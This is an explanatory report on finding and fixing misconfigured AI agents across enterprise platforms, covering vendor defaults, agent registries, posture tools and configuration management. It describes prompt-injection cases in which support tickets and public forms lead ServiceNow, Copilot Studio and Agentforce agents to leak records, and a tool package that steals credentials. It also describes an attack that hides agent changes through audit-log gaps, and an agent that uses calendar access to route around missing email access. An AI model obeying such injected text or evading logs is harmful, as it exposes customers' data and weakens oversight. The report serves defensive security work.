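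Research on filters and model defences gives some grounds for optimism. Hayum and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on classifiers that stop chatbots from giving out dangerous information. Testers of an early version found four universal jailbreaks, which are wordings that defeat the safeguards across many questions. They found none in 1,700 hours of attempts on a later version, which added only about 1% to computing costs. But the same submission cites a study by Nasr and colleagues of 12 defences that were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time. The Anthropic results also concern people trying to misuse a chatbot, and nobody has yet shown that the method works as well for an agent reading strangers' emails.

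Sometimes an agent causes harm even though there is no attacker and no component has failed. Anthropic (2026), in its submission to the government, gives the example of an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The user had given it access to the calendar, and it used that access to do what it was asked. One company might find this resourceful, while another might consider it a breach of its rules. A developer could train the model never to do it, but that would remove a behaviour some customers want.

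In January 2026, NIST asked companies and researchers how patching or updating agents differs from updating ordinary software and AI that doesn't act by itself. Two computing research bodies replied, in a response published by CRA (2026), that debugging an agent is "incredibly difficult" because an adaptable system is less predictable than the software that code review and testing were designed for. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-5) found widespread agreement that established cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a separate digest of the replies by the Technology Policy Institute, reports that respondents considered defences inside the model insufficient against prompt injection.

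Model updates are still useful. If an update cuts the success rate of an attack from 20% to 1%, it prevents most of the leaks on every agent that uses the model, which writing to makers could not do in a day. But the vendor cannot honestly tell customers that the flaw is gone. Customers still need limits on what an agent can do when an attack succeeds, and many of those limits are settings.

### Changing a default

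Costello also found that ServiceNow's default settings let agents find one another and pass on parts of tasks they can't finish alone. According to AppOmni, the standard models support agent discovery by default, agents published to the same channel automatically join the same team, and every newly published agent is visible to its teammates. Many users and even administrators don't realise that their agents have been connected this way.

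In Costello's test, a user with few permissions wrote instructions in a support ticket. An administrator then asked a harmless agent to categorise the ticket. The agent read the instructions and enlisted a more powerful agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into one that the first user could read. This worked because agents normally run with the permissions of the person who starts them, in this case the administrator. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

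ServiceNow replied that the discovery behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News that this "isn't a bug in the AI", but called the finding alarming because the settings are easy to overlook. The powerful agent in the test was the Record Management agent, which ServiceNow removed in response to the impersonation bug. Attackers can no longer enlist that agent, but a customer's own agents may be able to do the same things.

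ServiceNow had reasons to leave the defaults alone. Some customers want agents to cooperate, and turning discovery off everywhere would break processes that depend on it. The attack also works only if the powerful agent can act without a person's approval. Customers can require approval for sensitive tools, or put agents in separate teams so that one reading tickets from strangers cannot call on one that edits records. AppOmni recommends both. But for either remedy, an administrator must know that the problem exists and work out which agents need one another. Hayum and colleagues argue that most users won't do security work by hand, so developers should make the safe setting the default.

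Even if ServiceNow had changed its defaults, agents that customers had already built might have stayed the same, partly because many platforms copy the default into an agent's configuration when someone creates the agent. Changing the default later affects only new agents. A platform can instead leave the setting blank and look up the current default each time an agent runs, so a new default immediately applies to every agent whose maker never chose a value.

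A vendor could also overwrite the stored copies, but it cannot tell a deliberate choice from an oversight, as with the retailer's missing approval step. Leaving existing agents alone preserves the deliberate choices and avoids breaking anything on the day of the change, but it keeps the overlooked agents exposed.

Microsoft faced this choice in 2021 with Power Apps portals, a tool for building public websites on top of business data. Customers could publish a list of records as a data feed, which anyone on the internet could read unless the customer also turned on a separate permissions setting. The security company UpGuard found that 47 organisations, including Microsoft, had exposed a total of 38 million records this way. The records included Covid-19 contact tracing data and job applicants' social security numbers. When UpGuard reported the problem in June, Microsoft replied that the behaviour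 was by design.

By August, Microsoft had turned the permissions setting on by default for new portals and released a tool for owners to check existing ones. The new default protected future makers even if they knew nothing about the problem. For portals already online, someone still had to run the tool, understand the result and change the setting. UpGuard had spent part of the summer contacting exposed organisations one by one.

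The delay can be long. Suppose the vendor in the earlier example turns on approval before sending by default, but only for new agents. All 6,000 risky agents keep their old setting until customers retire or rebuild them. If customers do this to 3% of the remaining ones each month (an invented rate), 4,163 will still be running after a year, and half will remain after almost two years. The forgotten agents are likely to be among the last to go, because nobody is thinking about replacing them.

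In 2026, Salesforce chose a safer default for agents that send email. According to CSO, Capsule found that agents built with Agentforce, Salesforce's agent builder, treated text from a public form as trusted instructions, just as Copilot Studio agents had. A person posing as a sales lead could get an agent to email out customer records, and Capsule found no cap on how many. Claw Times reports that a Salesforce spokesperson said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that human confirmation was now on by default for actions involving email. It is unclear from the quoted statement whether this changed agents that customers had already configured.

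Human confirmation can catch more attacks than a filter, because a person can notice an odd recipient whatever wording the attacker used. But it also takes more effort, and Anthropic argues that people who must approve every action lose much of the benefit and might as well do the work themselves. Hayum and colleagues warn that approval can become an illusion when an agent takes 50 actions and shows a person only three. As the ServiceNow bug showed, approval gives no protection if the attacker can pose as the approver. If confirmation is only a default, makers can also switch it off when replies pile up.

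### Enforcing a policy on agents that already exist

The vendor can enforce a rule on existing agents without waiting for their makers, either when an agent runs or when its maker publishes a change. The platform blocks any action or combination of settings that breaks the rule, so the agent's stored settings can stay as they are.

In early 2025, Microsoft ended exemptions from data policies for Copilot Studio agents and turned on enforcement for every organisation. Administrators on Microsoft's business platform can use these policies to sort connectors, the links to services such as databases and mailboxes, into groups. A policy can block a connector outright or forbid makers from using connectors from different groups together. Before the change, organisations could exempt their agents or show makers warnings without stopping them.

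Unlike the change to Power Apps portals, this one covered existing agents as well as new ones. A maker whose agent used a forbidden connector had to remove the connector, or persuade an administrator to change the policy, before publishing again. This was easier for Microsoft than changing thousands of individual settings would have been, because it was enforcing policies that the customers' own administrators had already written.

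This also limited the change, because enforcement did nothing for an organisation with no data policy for its agents. Even a well-maintained policy can be too coarse for the retailer's agent, which needs both the customer database and email. The agent stops working if the administrator puts the two connectors in separate groups. Putting them in the same group allows the agent to send an order history to the customer who asked for it, but may also allow it to send one to a stranger.

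A vendor can write narrower rules itself. After the security company Noma Labs reported an earlier Agentforce flaw in September 2025, Salesforce began enforcing lists of trusted web addresses so that agents could not send data to other sites. Claw Times reports that the flaw Capsule found got around this rule because the data left by email. The rule was still useful because it closed one route however an attacker worded the attack. But data can leave an agent by several routes, and attackers have a reason to look for another when a policy covers only one.

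CaMeL, a research design by Debenedetti and colleagues that Hayum and colleagues describe, applies this idea more generally. It records where each piece of data came from, and ordinary code checks that record before the agent acts. If instructions in a hostile email lead the model to try to send a calendar to a new address, the code compares the address with an approved list and blocks the message. This check works even if the model is completely fooled. But someone has to write a sensible policy for each agent, and the code can check little when the damage is a false statement in a summary.

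It is hard for the vendor to choose a rule that is strict enough to be effective but that most customers can accept, since a restriction that suits the retailer may break another customer's agent. The vendor can run the rule in a mode that only reports violations, find out which agents it would break, and give their owners a deadline and a way to request exceptions. This takes weeks or months, and some owners will ignore the notice until the rule stops their agents, though by then it will have stopped the dangerous action too.

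### When one change reaches every machine

A central fix reaches thousands of customers at once, and so does any mistake in it. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, which makes security software, sent a faulty update to customers' Windows machines around the world. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

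The update was a small file of instructions for recognising new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike later found that the file led its software to read a 21st input when the software supplied only 20. The software ran so deep in Windows that this error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's checks had missed the mismatch, partly because earlier tests had never required the software to read the 21st input.

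Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of CrowdStrike's software to avoid this kind of failure. That did not protect them, because their choice applied only to versions of the program, not to the files that specified what it should look for.

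Updating an agent platform's filter is a similar change. The vendor has good reason to release the update quickly, because attackers are already using the wording it blocks, and the update may seem too small to need much testing. If the new filter treats every email containing an order number as an attack, the retailer's agent and thousands like it will stop answering customers within minutes.

A hosted vendor should be able to recover faster than CrowdStrike did, because it can restore the old filter on its own servers without visiting anyone's computer. But it cannot recover the hours of missed work or recall an email that a faulty update let an agent send.

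How cautious the vendor should be depends on the flaw. With ServiceNow's shared credential, every day of delay left customers open to takeover, and the repair changed little that they relied on. A rule that makes 6,000 agents wait for approval is much more likely to interrupt useful work. Unless attackers are already exploiting the gap, the vendor can try the rule on a few hundred agents first (a staged rollout) and see what breaks while the others keep working.

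## Finding the affected agents with registries and posture tools

After the vendor has made every central fix it can, the 6,000 agents in the earlier example still have their three dangerous settings, which only the customers can safely change. Each customer first has to find out which agents it has and which of them have all three settings.

For the first task, an organisation keeps a registry, a list of its agents with their owners, versions and status. For the second, it uses a posture tool, software that reads agents' configurations and compares them with security rules. Practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that the inventory has to come first. One said, "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex."

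### What a registry must record

To get the retailer's support agent repaired, someone who hears about a flaw needs to know not only the agent's name but also whom to ask about it, whether it uses the flawed part, and how much damage an attacker could do with it.

| Detail in the record | Why a repair depends on it |
|---|---|
| Owner | Someone has to explain what the agent is for before anyone changes it |
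| Version and date of last change | The maker may already have fixed the agent, or undone an earlier fix |
| Model | A flaw in one model version affects only the agents that use it |
| Tools and data sources | The danger often comes from a combination of them |
| Credentials and permissions | They determine how far a hijacked agent could reach |
| Audience | It shows who could misuse the agent, and who will notice if it stops |

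Microsoft's security software has columns for all of these, and for the agent's instructions, triggers, memory settings and links to other agents. It stores several snapshots of each agent over time, so Microsoft tells customers to select the latest one when they search. The older snapshots could help an investigator estimate when someone removed an approval step.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a more detailed record, modelled on the "bill of materials" that software suppliers already publish so that customers can find every program containing a faulty component. Besides software components, the record would list an agent's prompts, initial memory contents, training data and tool servers. Tool servers matter because whoever runs one can change the text it sends to an agent without touching the agent's settings. Many use the Model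 Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Each server's entry would include its version, permissions, last audit date and a digital fingerprint that would change if someone altered the package. There is no agreed standard for such records yet, and no software to produce them.

### How agents get into Agent 365

Microsoft's registry is part of Agent 365, which went on general sale on 1 May 2026. Microsoft's *Connect existing agents* explains that agents from Copilot Studio, Agent Builder and Foundry, the company's platform for developers, enter the registry automatically. If the retailer built its support agent in Copilot Studio, the agent is therefore already there. For other agents, someone has to connect the platform they run on or add Microsoft's code to each agent.

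An administrator connects an outside platform through registry sync, a feature Microsoft still labels a preview. Microsoft lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie as supported platforms. The administrator enters credentials for each connection and presses a button to copy the agents into the registry. For now, a new Salesforce agent may be missing from the registry until someone presses the button again, though Microsoft promises scheduled syncs in a future release. The login Microsoft asks for on Amazon's platform is also a security risk, because an attacker who obtained it could run and delete agents as well as list them.

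Even some agents on Microsoft's own platforms are missing from the registry. According to Microsoft, administrators can see unpublished drafts from Copilot Studio but not from Agent Builder, Foundry or SharePoint. Microsoft also warns that totals may differ slightly between the registry and its usage reports because the two update at different times. A customer counting repaired agents should therefore take all its counts from the same source.

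An agent can also appear in the registry without having an identity that administrators can manage. *The Agent Registry*, a guide from the identity security vendor Semperis, describes "registry-only" agents, which have a record but no identity of their own in Entra, Microsoft's login service. Administrators can see these agents but cannot use Entra to control their access as they would an employee's. If an agent does have an Entra identity and an administrator disables it, the registry still shows the agent as available, although its attempts to log in should fail.

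Agents on employees' own computers are the hardest to list. Microsoft's security software can find some of them, but only supported agents on Windows machines with the right licence. It does not check the agents' settings or raise alerts about them. It also would not find an agent that an employee wrote for a Linux server.

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested how well software can find agents that the IT department never approved. They argue that behaviour alone cannot identify an agent, because every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connecting to an ordinary online service instead of a language model. Their open-source detector therefore checks which service a program contacts, and combines this with evidence from configuration files, installed software and records of what has run on the machine.

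The test ran five times on one computer and covered 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless programs. Two simple rules based on behaviour wrongly flagged every harmless program. The new detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most of the runs. However, it caught agents that run only now and then in only about one scan in three, and it missed very short-lived agents and those inside a Linux system running within Windows.

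Repeated scanning helps detect agents that run only occasionally. The detector runs every hour, and if each scan had an independent one-in-three chance of catching such an agent, eight scans would have a 1 − (2/3)⁸, or about 96%, chance of catching it at least once. But scans at half past the hour could always miss an agent that starts at ten past and finishes by twenty past. Canale and Soulis designed the detector they tested, and they acknowledge that the trial is too small to rank it against others.

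### The 2026 move to a new registration interface

Developers who build agents outside Microsoft's platforms can add them to the registry through an API. Microsoft replaced this API in 2026. The old one was a preview that Microsoft did not support for production use, but some organisations had registered agents through it.

In April, Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026) told customers that the registry pages in Entra would close on 1 May and that Agent 365 would become the "single source of truth". Microsoft admitted that the notice was short. It said that customers would have to re-register some agents but that the change would not affect how agents worked.

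Microsoft gave the details on 1 May in *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026). It would begin retiring the old interface on 15 June, and agents registered only through that interface would "stop functioning" unless someone registered them again first. Customers had at most 45 days to do this, and some may have had little more than two weeks, because Microsoft expected to finish introducing the new interface in late May. Copilot Studio and Foundry agents were exempt, so the retailer's agent would have been unaffected.

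The new interface is available only to organisations that have ordered Agent 365, according to Topedia's *Retirement of the agentRegistry API and new licensing requirements* (2026). In May, Microsoft (2026) set the licence price at $15 a month for each person who manages agents, sponsors them or has them do work on their behalf, unless the organisation buys Agent 365 as part of a larger package.

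A second change, on 1 July, did affect Copilot Studio. From that date, customers needed an Agent 365 licence to find Copilot Studio and Foundry agents in Microsoft's security software and check their settings. Older security licences had previously covered this. Customers with the new licence still had to reconnect agents on other companies' clouds, recreate some rules for blocking dangerous actions, and rewrite saved searches because the table of agents had a new name. The new table is named AgentInfo in Microsoft's transition guide but AgentsInfo on the page describing its contents, so an administrator who followed the guide could write a search that failed.

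Other vendors have made similar changes. AWS's *Comprehensive registry migration guide* required everyone who had used the preview of Amazon's agent registry to migrate when the finished version appeared in August 2026. Such changes are common in new products, but they matter more in a registry than in most software. Microsoft's instructions began with identifying every agent registered through the old interface. An organisation that had lost track of its agents would have struggled to do that, and the forgotten agents were the most likely to miss the deadline.

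### Gaps in logs and administrative interfaces

A registry shows how an agent is set up, and an audit log should show who changed it and when. In August 2025, Katie Knowles, a security researcher at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found that Copilot Studio was not recording several changes that Microsoft's documentation listed as recorded. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) lists four: changing an agent's login requirement, changing where it logs conversations, sharing it with more people, and publishing a new version.

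Together these gaps could hide a serious attack. Someone with permission to edit an agent could remove its login requirement, turn off its conversation log, publish it and then extract its data as an anonymous visitor. The security team would have no record of the changes or the conversation.

Microsoft rated the problem "important", and by mid-October Knowles had confirmed that all four events were appearing in the log. When she repeated the tests in November, two of them were missing again. These were the changes to the login requirement and to conversation logging, which an attacker would most want to hide. In March 2026 Microsoft told her that its engineers could not reproduce the problem, but she was still seeing the events only occasionally or not at all. A missing log entry is therefore not proof that nobody changed an agent.

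Administrators also cannot automate some of what they can do by hand. A customer that needs to correct 300 agents would want a program to do it. In late July 2026, michev.info's *The sad state of governance APIs for Copilot and Agent 365*, a review by an independent Microsoft specialist, found that the supported version of the Agent 365 programming interface let programs read information but not change it. A program could list all 251 agents in the reviewer's test organisation, but changing who could use an agent required either a trial version of the interface or the website. Programs could change only five of the few dozen Copilot and Agent 365 settings on the administration pages, and none of the five controls what a customer-built agent may do. One, for example, pins Copilot's chat window for employees.

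### From settings to a repair

A posture tool first collects the agents' settings. Microsoft's security software, Defender, gets them from Agent 365 and from a connection to the business platform beneath Copilot Studio. Microsoft warns that if the customer has not set up these services, searches of the agent table fail and return no results. An inexperienced administrator could easily conclude that there are no risky agents.

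The tool then maps what each agent can reach by combining the records into a network, with agents, logins, databases and computers as points and permissions as the links. Microsoft gives the example of an attack path from an address anyone on the internet can contact, through an agent, to a store of sensitive files. For the retailer, such a path would run from the support mailbox through the agent to the customer database, then out through the email action.

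Once the tool has the settings and the map, it can apply its rules. In February 2026, Microsoft published a list of ten common Copilot Studio misconfigurations, with ready-made searches for Defender. Each search finds agents that may have a problem, but a person still has to judge each one.

| Misconfiguration | What the search picks out | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Broad sharing | Agents open to the whole organisation or to other organisations | Whether all those people need the agent |
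| No login | Agents that anyone with the link can use | Whether the agent is meant for the public |
| Risky web requests | Requests that are unencrypted, use unusual ports or bypass an approved connector | Whether the job really needs a direct request |
| Email that can leak data | Email actions that the model fills in, or that send to outside mailboxes | Who should be able to receive the messages |
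| Dormant parts | Agents unused or unmodified for 30 days, and unused actions | Whether the agent is abandoned or seasonal |
| Maker's login | Agents and tools that run with the maker's access | Whether they could use each user's own access |
| Credentials in the agent's logic | Text that looks like a password or key | Whether the key still works, and where to store it safely |
| MCP tools | Any agent with such a tool | Whether the agent still needs the tool |
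| No instructions | Agents whose model chooses the steps without written guidance | What the agent is supposed to do |
| No active owner | Agents whose owners' accounts are disabled | Who should take over the agent, or whether to retire it |

The ten searches vary in how much a match proves. A working key pasted into an agent's logic is a flaw whatever the agent does, but having an MCP tool is only a reason to look more closely. The searches can also miss the problems they are meant to find. Microsoft's published search for pasted credentials checks for the formats of well-known keys, so it would not match an ordinary password in the middle of a sentence.

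A large customer may have hundreds of findings, so the tool has to rank them. *AI Agent Posture Management* (2026), an explainer from Obsidian Security, which sells such a tool, recommends ranking agents by combinations of risks. An agent might be a medium risk if every employee can use it or if it has an administrator's login to the finance system, but it is critical if both are true. Microsoft Defender similarly assesses an agent's exposure to prompt injection from its combination of tools. It recommends adding human approval for agents that, like the retailer's, are highly exposed and act with little supervision.

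Someone then has to act on the finding. *Respond to Risk Recommendations*, Palo Alto Networks' manual for another posture tool, describes how an administrator opens a finding, reads the description and decides whether the risk is real. The administrator can then create a ticket in Jira or ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work, for someone else to investigate and fix the agent. On some platforms the tool can also take the agent offline. The dashboard takes an hour to show the result.

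Microsoft advises administrators to ask the owner whether a setting is intentional before changing it, which is sensible but takes time. Only people with one of two senior administrator roles can assign a new owner to an abandoned agent, so a security analyst who finds one may have to wait for a colleague. Microsoft also explained in an earlier guide to the registry that when a developer updates a published agent, users keep the old version until an administrator approves the new one. If nobody checked the approval queue, the flawed version of the retailer's agent could keep running for a week after its maker had fixed it.

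### Writing one rule as a condition

The search closest to the retailer's problem finds agents that let the model decide where an email goes. In plain language, Microsoft's code flags a Copilot Studio agent when all of these are true:

- nobody has deleted the agent
- the model chooses which actions to take
- the agent has the standard Outlook action for sending an email
- the maker has not fixed any of that action's inputs

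The last line limits the rule to agents whose email action has no fixed inputs. An email action has several inputs, including the recipient, the subject and the body. If a maker fixes the subject as "Your order" and lets the model choose the recipient, the search skips the agent, although a hostile email could still make it send records to a stranger. The rule also covers just one email action, so it would miss an agent that sends mail through another service.

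It ignores two of the three settings that make the 6,000 agents dangerous, too. It does not check whether strangers can write to the agent or whether the agent can look up sensitive records. A rule for the example needs four parts:

**affected = E and R and S and not A**

Here E means that email from outside reaches the agent, R that the agent can read sensitive records, S that it can send messages, and A that a person must approve each message. For the retailer's agent, E, R and S are true and A is false, so the rule flags it. If the retailer turns on approval, A becomes true and the agent is no longer affected. Making any one of E, R or S false would also clear the agent, so the retailer can read the possible repairs from the formula.

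Filling in the four values is harder than writing the formula. Microsoft's table has columns for triggers, data sources and tools, which help with E, R and S. It has no column specifically for approval, so the tool would have to look for that in the detailed configuration. It also has no column for whether a data source is sensitive, so the customer would have to specify that.

If an agent's entry for data sources is blank, a simple rule treats R as false and clears the agent, even though nobody knows what it can read. A better rule would put such agents on a separate list for someone to check.

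A posture tool can also apply the rule to a chain of agents that have all three settings between them, though no single agent has all three. It can use the record of connected agents to test the chain as a group, but this will also flag some groups whose agents never pass customer data to one another.

### Declared settings and actual access

Microsoft's table includes columns called DeclaredTools and DeclaredDataSources. "Declared" is the right word because an agent's configuration describes what its maker connected, but the systems it connects to determine what it can actually reach.

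Suppose the retailer's agent has one tool, labelled "look up order". The tool logs in to the customer database with a credential that also allows reading payment details and editing addresses. An attacker who hijacks the agent can use this extra access if the tool accepts any database query, but not if it accepts only an order number. Both versions could look the same in a list of declared tools.

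The gap tends to grow over time. Obsidian Security points out that people add permissions to an account, roles come to include other roles, and new connections inherit existing access, while the agent's configuration stays the same. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an example from software development. If a developer logs an agent in with one common type of access token, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. It can use them in every code repository the developer can open, even if the developer wanted help with only one.

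A tool's code can also do things its description leaves out. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, describe a tool package that does its advertised job while secretly reading a file of credentials and sending it to an attacker. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some with real tool servers they had altered to behave maliciously. They then compared detectors that used the tool descriptions and the agent's conversation with detectors that used a record of what the programs did on the computer. Each kind of evidence revealed attacks that the other handled poorly, and combining them generally worked best. A posture tool that reads only settings has neither the conversation nor that record.

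Declared settings can also overstate an agent's access. If the database credential has expired, the rule still flags the agent, even though the agent can no longer read any records.

One way to find out what an agent can really reach is to check its login's permissions in the database. Another is to watch what the agent does, and Obsidian Security uses runtime activity to work out effective access. But activity reveals only the permissions an agent has used. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts used just 1% of their permissions, so watching them would have missed most of their access. Watching the retailer's agent would likewise miss its unused permission to read payment details, which is the permission an attacker would want.

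### How many of the 6,000 a search would find

Suppose that the registry covers 75% of the 20,000 agents in the example, and that affected and unaffected agents are equally likely to be in it. It then contains 4,500 of the 6,000 affected agents and 10,500 of the 14,000 unaffected ones. Suppose also that the rule flags 80% of the affected agents in the registry and wrongly flags 5% of the unaffected ones there.

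| | Affected agents | Unaffected agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| All agents | 6,000 | 14,000 |
| Missing from the registry | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| In the registry but not flagged | 900 | 9,975 |
| Flagged | 3,600 | 525 |

The search finds 3,600 of the 6,000, because 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. This could be the source of the 60% in the earlier recall calculation. The search misses the other 2,400, mostly because they aren't in the registry. A perfect rule with the same registry would find only 4,500, while a complete registry with the same rule would find 4,800.

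About 87% of the 4,125 flagged agents have the flaw. The 1,000 customers would have an average of about four flagged agents each. False alarms make up a much larger share of the findings when a flaw is rare. If only 200 of the 20,000 agents were affected, the same search would find 120 of them and raise about 740 false alarms. Roughly six out of every seven findings would then be wrong, and administrators might reasonably stop reading them.

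The assumption that all agents are equally likely to be registered is probably too generous, because a maker who skips registration may well skip other precautions. If the registry covered only 60% of the affected agents, the search would find 2,880.

### What independent tests show

These percentages are invented because good measurements are scarce. Most of what is known about posture tools comes from the companies that sell them, including Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Obsidian Security. Their manuals are reliable enough about which features a product has, but contain little information about how many risky agents it misses.

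Sellers' figures on unseen agents need similar caution. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026), a promotional article based on a report by the security company Reco, counts about 1,280 outside products with built-in AI in the environments studied. Only about 282 were behind single sign-on, which lets employees use one company login for many services. The article calls the other thousand invisible to identity systems by default, which may be true, but a company can still know about a product from invoices or its own records. Canale and Soulis also cite a vendor's estimate that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI, and such a vendor benefits if customers believe they are missing the rest.

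Nobody seems to have published an independent test of how many misconfigured agents a posture tool finds at real customers. Researchers have tested related software that scans agent "skills" for malicious content. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular task.

The results vary widely. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a skill scanner from the technology company Cisco caught 91% of malicious skills but also flagged 55% of harmless ones. With a language model added, the scanner caught fewer malicious skills (85%) and flagged more harmless ones (67%). *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested a local set-up of Cisco's scanner on a different collection of skills, where it flagged only 0.4% of harmless skills but caught just 6.5% of malicious ones. Another scanner in that test, SkillFortify, caught 55% of malicious skills and flagged 42% of harmless ones.

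Scanners also differ in which skills they flag. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills. Two or more scanners flagged 2,370, but all five flagged only 33. They can't all have been accurate, but the comparison doesn't show which one was right.

*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 5,520 cases and reports far better results for a scanner tested on it. With the strongest language models, the scanner scored above 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The benchmark may be sound, and a better language model may explain part of the difference. But the same team designed the benchmark and the scanner, so a customer should not expect the same score on its own agents.

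Finding malicious text in a skill is harder than checking whether an approval setting is on, so posture tools may well do better than these scanners. But a search with a false-alarm rate like those in the tests would be close to useless. At a rate of 55%, the search in the example would wrongly flag 5,775 agents, more than the 3,600 it correctly found.

A customer can test its own tool rather than rely on published figures. It can build a few harmless test agents with the dangerous settings and see how many the tool flags. It can also check a random sample of the agents the tool passed. In the example, 900 of the 10,875 unflagged agents in the registry have the flaw, so a sample of 200 would contain about 17 flawed agents.

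Checking whether the registry is complete requires a second list from another source, such as the mail server's record of automated senders. If that list contains 400 agents and 300 of them are in the registry, the registry covers roughly 75% of agents. The true figure may be lower, because unregistered agents may also be missing from the second list.

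## Changing many agents safely with configuration management

A customer that has found 300 flawed agents still has to correct their settings and notice if anyone changes them back, without stopping useful work. Administrators of large groups of servers faced the same problem in the 1990s and responded with configuration management, which means keeping the intended settings in a versioned record and using software to make the running systems match it.

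### From servers to agents

Before then, many organisations dealt with a malfunctioning server by wiping it and reinstalling everything, because they had no easy way to find out what had changed. Mark Burgess, who created an early configuration tool called Cfengine, compares this in *Testable System Administration* to demolishing a building to replace a light bulb.

With Cfengine, an administrator describes the state a server should be in, and the software works out what to change. In Burgess's example, a web server needs one extra module and has another with a security hole. The administrator writes that the list of modules must include the first and exclude the second. Cfengine edits only those two entries in the settings file, so the repair works whatever else the file contains. If the list is already correct, Cfengine leaves it alone, so running it again does no harm.

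Customer-configured agents need this kind of repair because their settings differ so much. The method also has a long record on servers. *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (2008), a research review, cites an estimate that Cfengine had run on 10,000 machines since 1993, and Burgess later wrote of millions. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, works on the same principle. Its documentation page *Controllers* compares the principle to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off to bring it closer to the chosen one. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) proposes defining agents this way, with their tools, memory settings and safety limits in a structured file that software can compare and enforce.

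In outline, the software runs this loop:

```
every hour:
    for each agent in the registry:
        desired = settings in the versioned record
        actual  = settings the platform reports
        for each setting in desired:
            if actual[setting] != desired[setting]:
                apply desired[setting]
                read the setting again and log the result
```

Suppose the retailer starts requiring a person to approve every email an agent sends outside the company. At 9:30 an administrator changes one line in the support agent's record from "approval: off" to "approval: on".

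| Time | Desired setting | Actual setting | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Off | Off | Nothing |
| 10:00 | On | Off | Turns approval on and checks that it is on |
| 11:00 | On | On | Nothing |
| 15:00 | On | Off | Turns approval on again and logs the change |

The 15:00 entry shows drift, which occurs when a running agent's settings differ from the intended ones. The maker had turned approval off at 14:20 because replies were piling up. The loop corrected this without anyone investigating, but for 40 minutes the agent could again send messages by itself. The loop also did nothing about the backlog of replies. If the maker has a good reason for an exception, someone has to add it to the record, or the software will undo the maker's change every hour.

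The loop can correct only what it can reach. Burgess points out that nobody can force a switched-off computer to install new software. Similarly, the loop can't reach an agent on a platform that the customer hasn't connected, so the software should report that agent's state as unknown, not as correct. Where programs can read settings but not change them, as with the supported interface for Agent 365 in July 2026, a person has to make most corrections by hand.

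### Which parts of an agent fit the method

| Part of the agent | What software can compare | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent's tools against an approved list | A change in the code behind a tool whose name stays the same |
| Permissions | The agent's access on the platform | Wider access that a database or mailbox gives to its login |
| Model version | The version in use against the approved one | A change behind a name that doesn't refer to one fixed version |
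| Prompt text | The exact wording | A change in how the model responds to that wording |
| Memory | Settings such as how long the agent keeps information | Whether what the agent has stored is true |

Tools and permissions fit configuration management best because ordinary code enforces them. If the record gives an agent no email tool and the platform enforces that, the agent can't send email through the platform, no matter what a stranger writes to it.

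Prompt text is just as easy to store and compare, but its effect depends on the model. The retailer could add the instruction "Never send an order history to anyone except the customer". The loop can confirm that the prompt contains this sentence, but not that the model will obey it when a hostile email contradicts it. If the platform has a setting that limits recipients, it is better to put the rule there.

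Configuration management doesn't suit memory well because memory is supposed to change as the agent works. If the software reset the support agent's memory to a saved copy every hour, it would delete a planted falsehood along with everything useful the agent had learned since that copy was made.

Burgess explains that the method also works best when settings are independent, because the software can then correct them in any order. But an agent's settings often interact. If the retailer has instructed the agent to write "your refund is on its way" and an approval requirement then delays the refund for two days, the customer has received a false promise even though both settings match the record.

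### Keeping a record of the whole agent

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes detailed advice on applying these ideas to agents. Its *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* gives three typical causes of drift: a manual tweak in one environment, a guardrail changed during an incident, and an experiment that nobody reversed. AWS tells customers to decide first which record is authoritative, because drift detection needs a record to compare against, and a wiki page isn't adequate for this.

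AWS recommends keeping two records. The first defines the agent's infrastructure as code, which existing AWS tools can compare with what is running. The second is a versioned store for prompts, guardrail settings and tool permissions, where any change in production needs a written reason and someone's approval. AWS also advises comparing complete snapshots of the settings on a schedule, to catch drift that builds up over months from changes too small to trigger an alert.

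A record of the prompt alone is not enough. Suppose the retailer's support agent could only look up orders in March, and a maker has since given it a tool for issuing refunds. If the retailer restores the March instructions, the agent will still be able to issue refunds, but its instructions will set no limits on them. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) compared five platforms that developers use to manage AI applications, including LangSmith and Langfuse. All five kept versions of prompts, but none had a built-in way to save an unchangeable version of the whole configuration.

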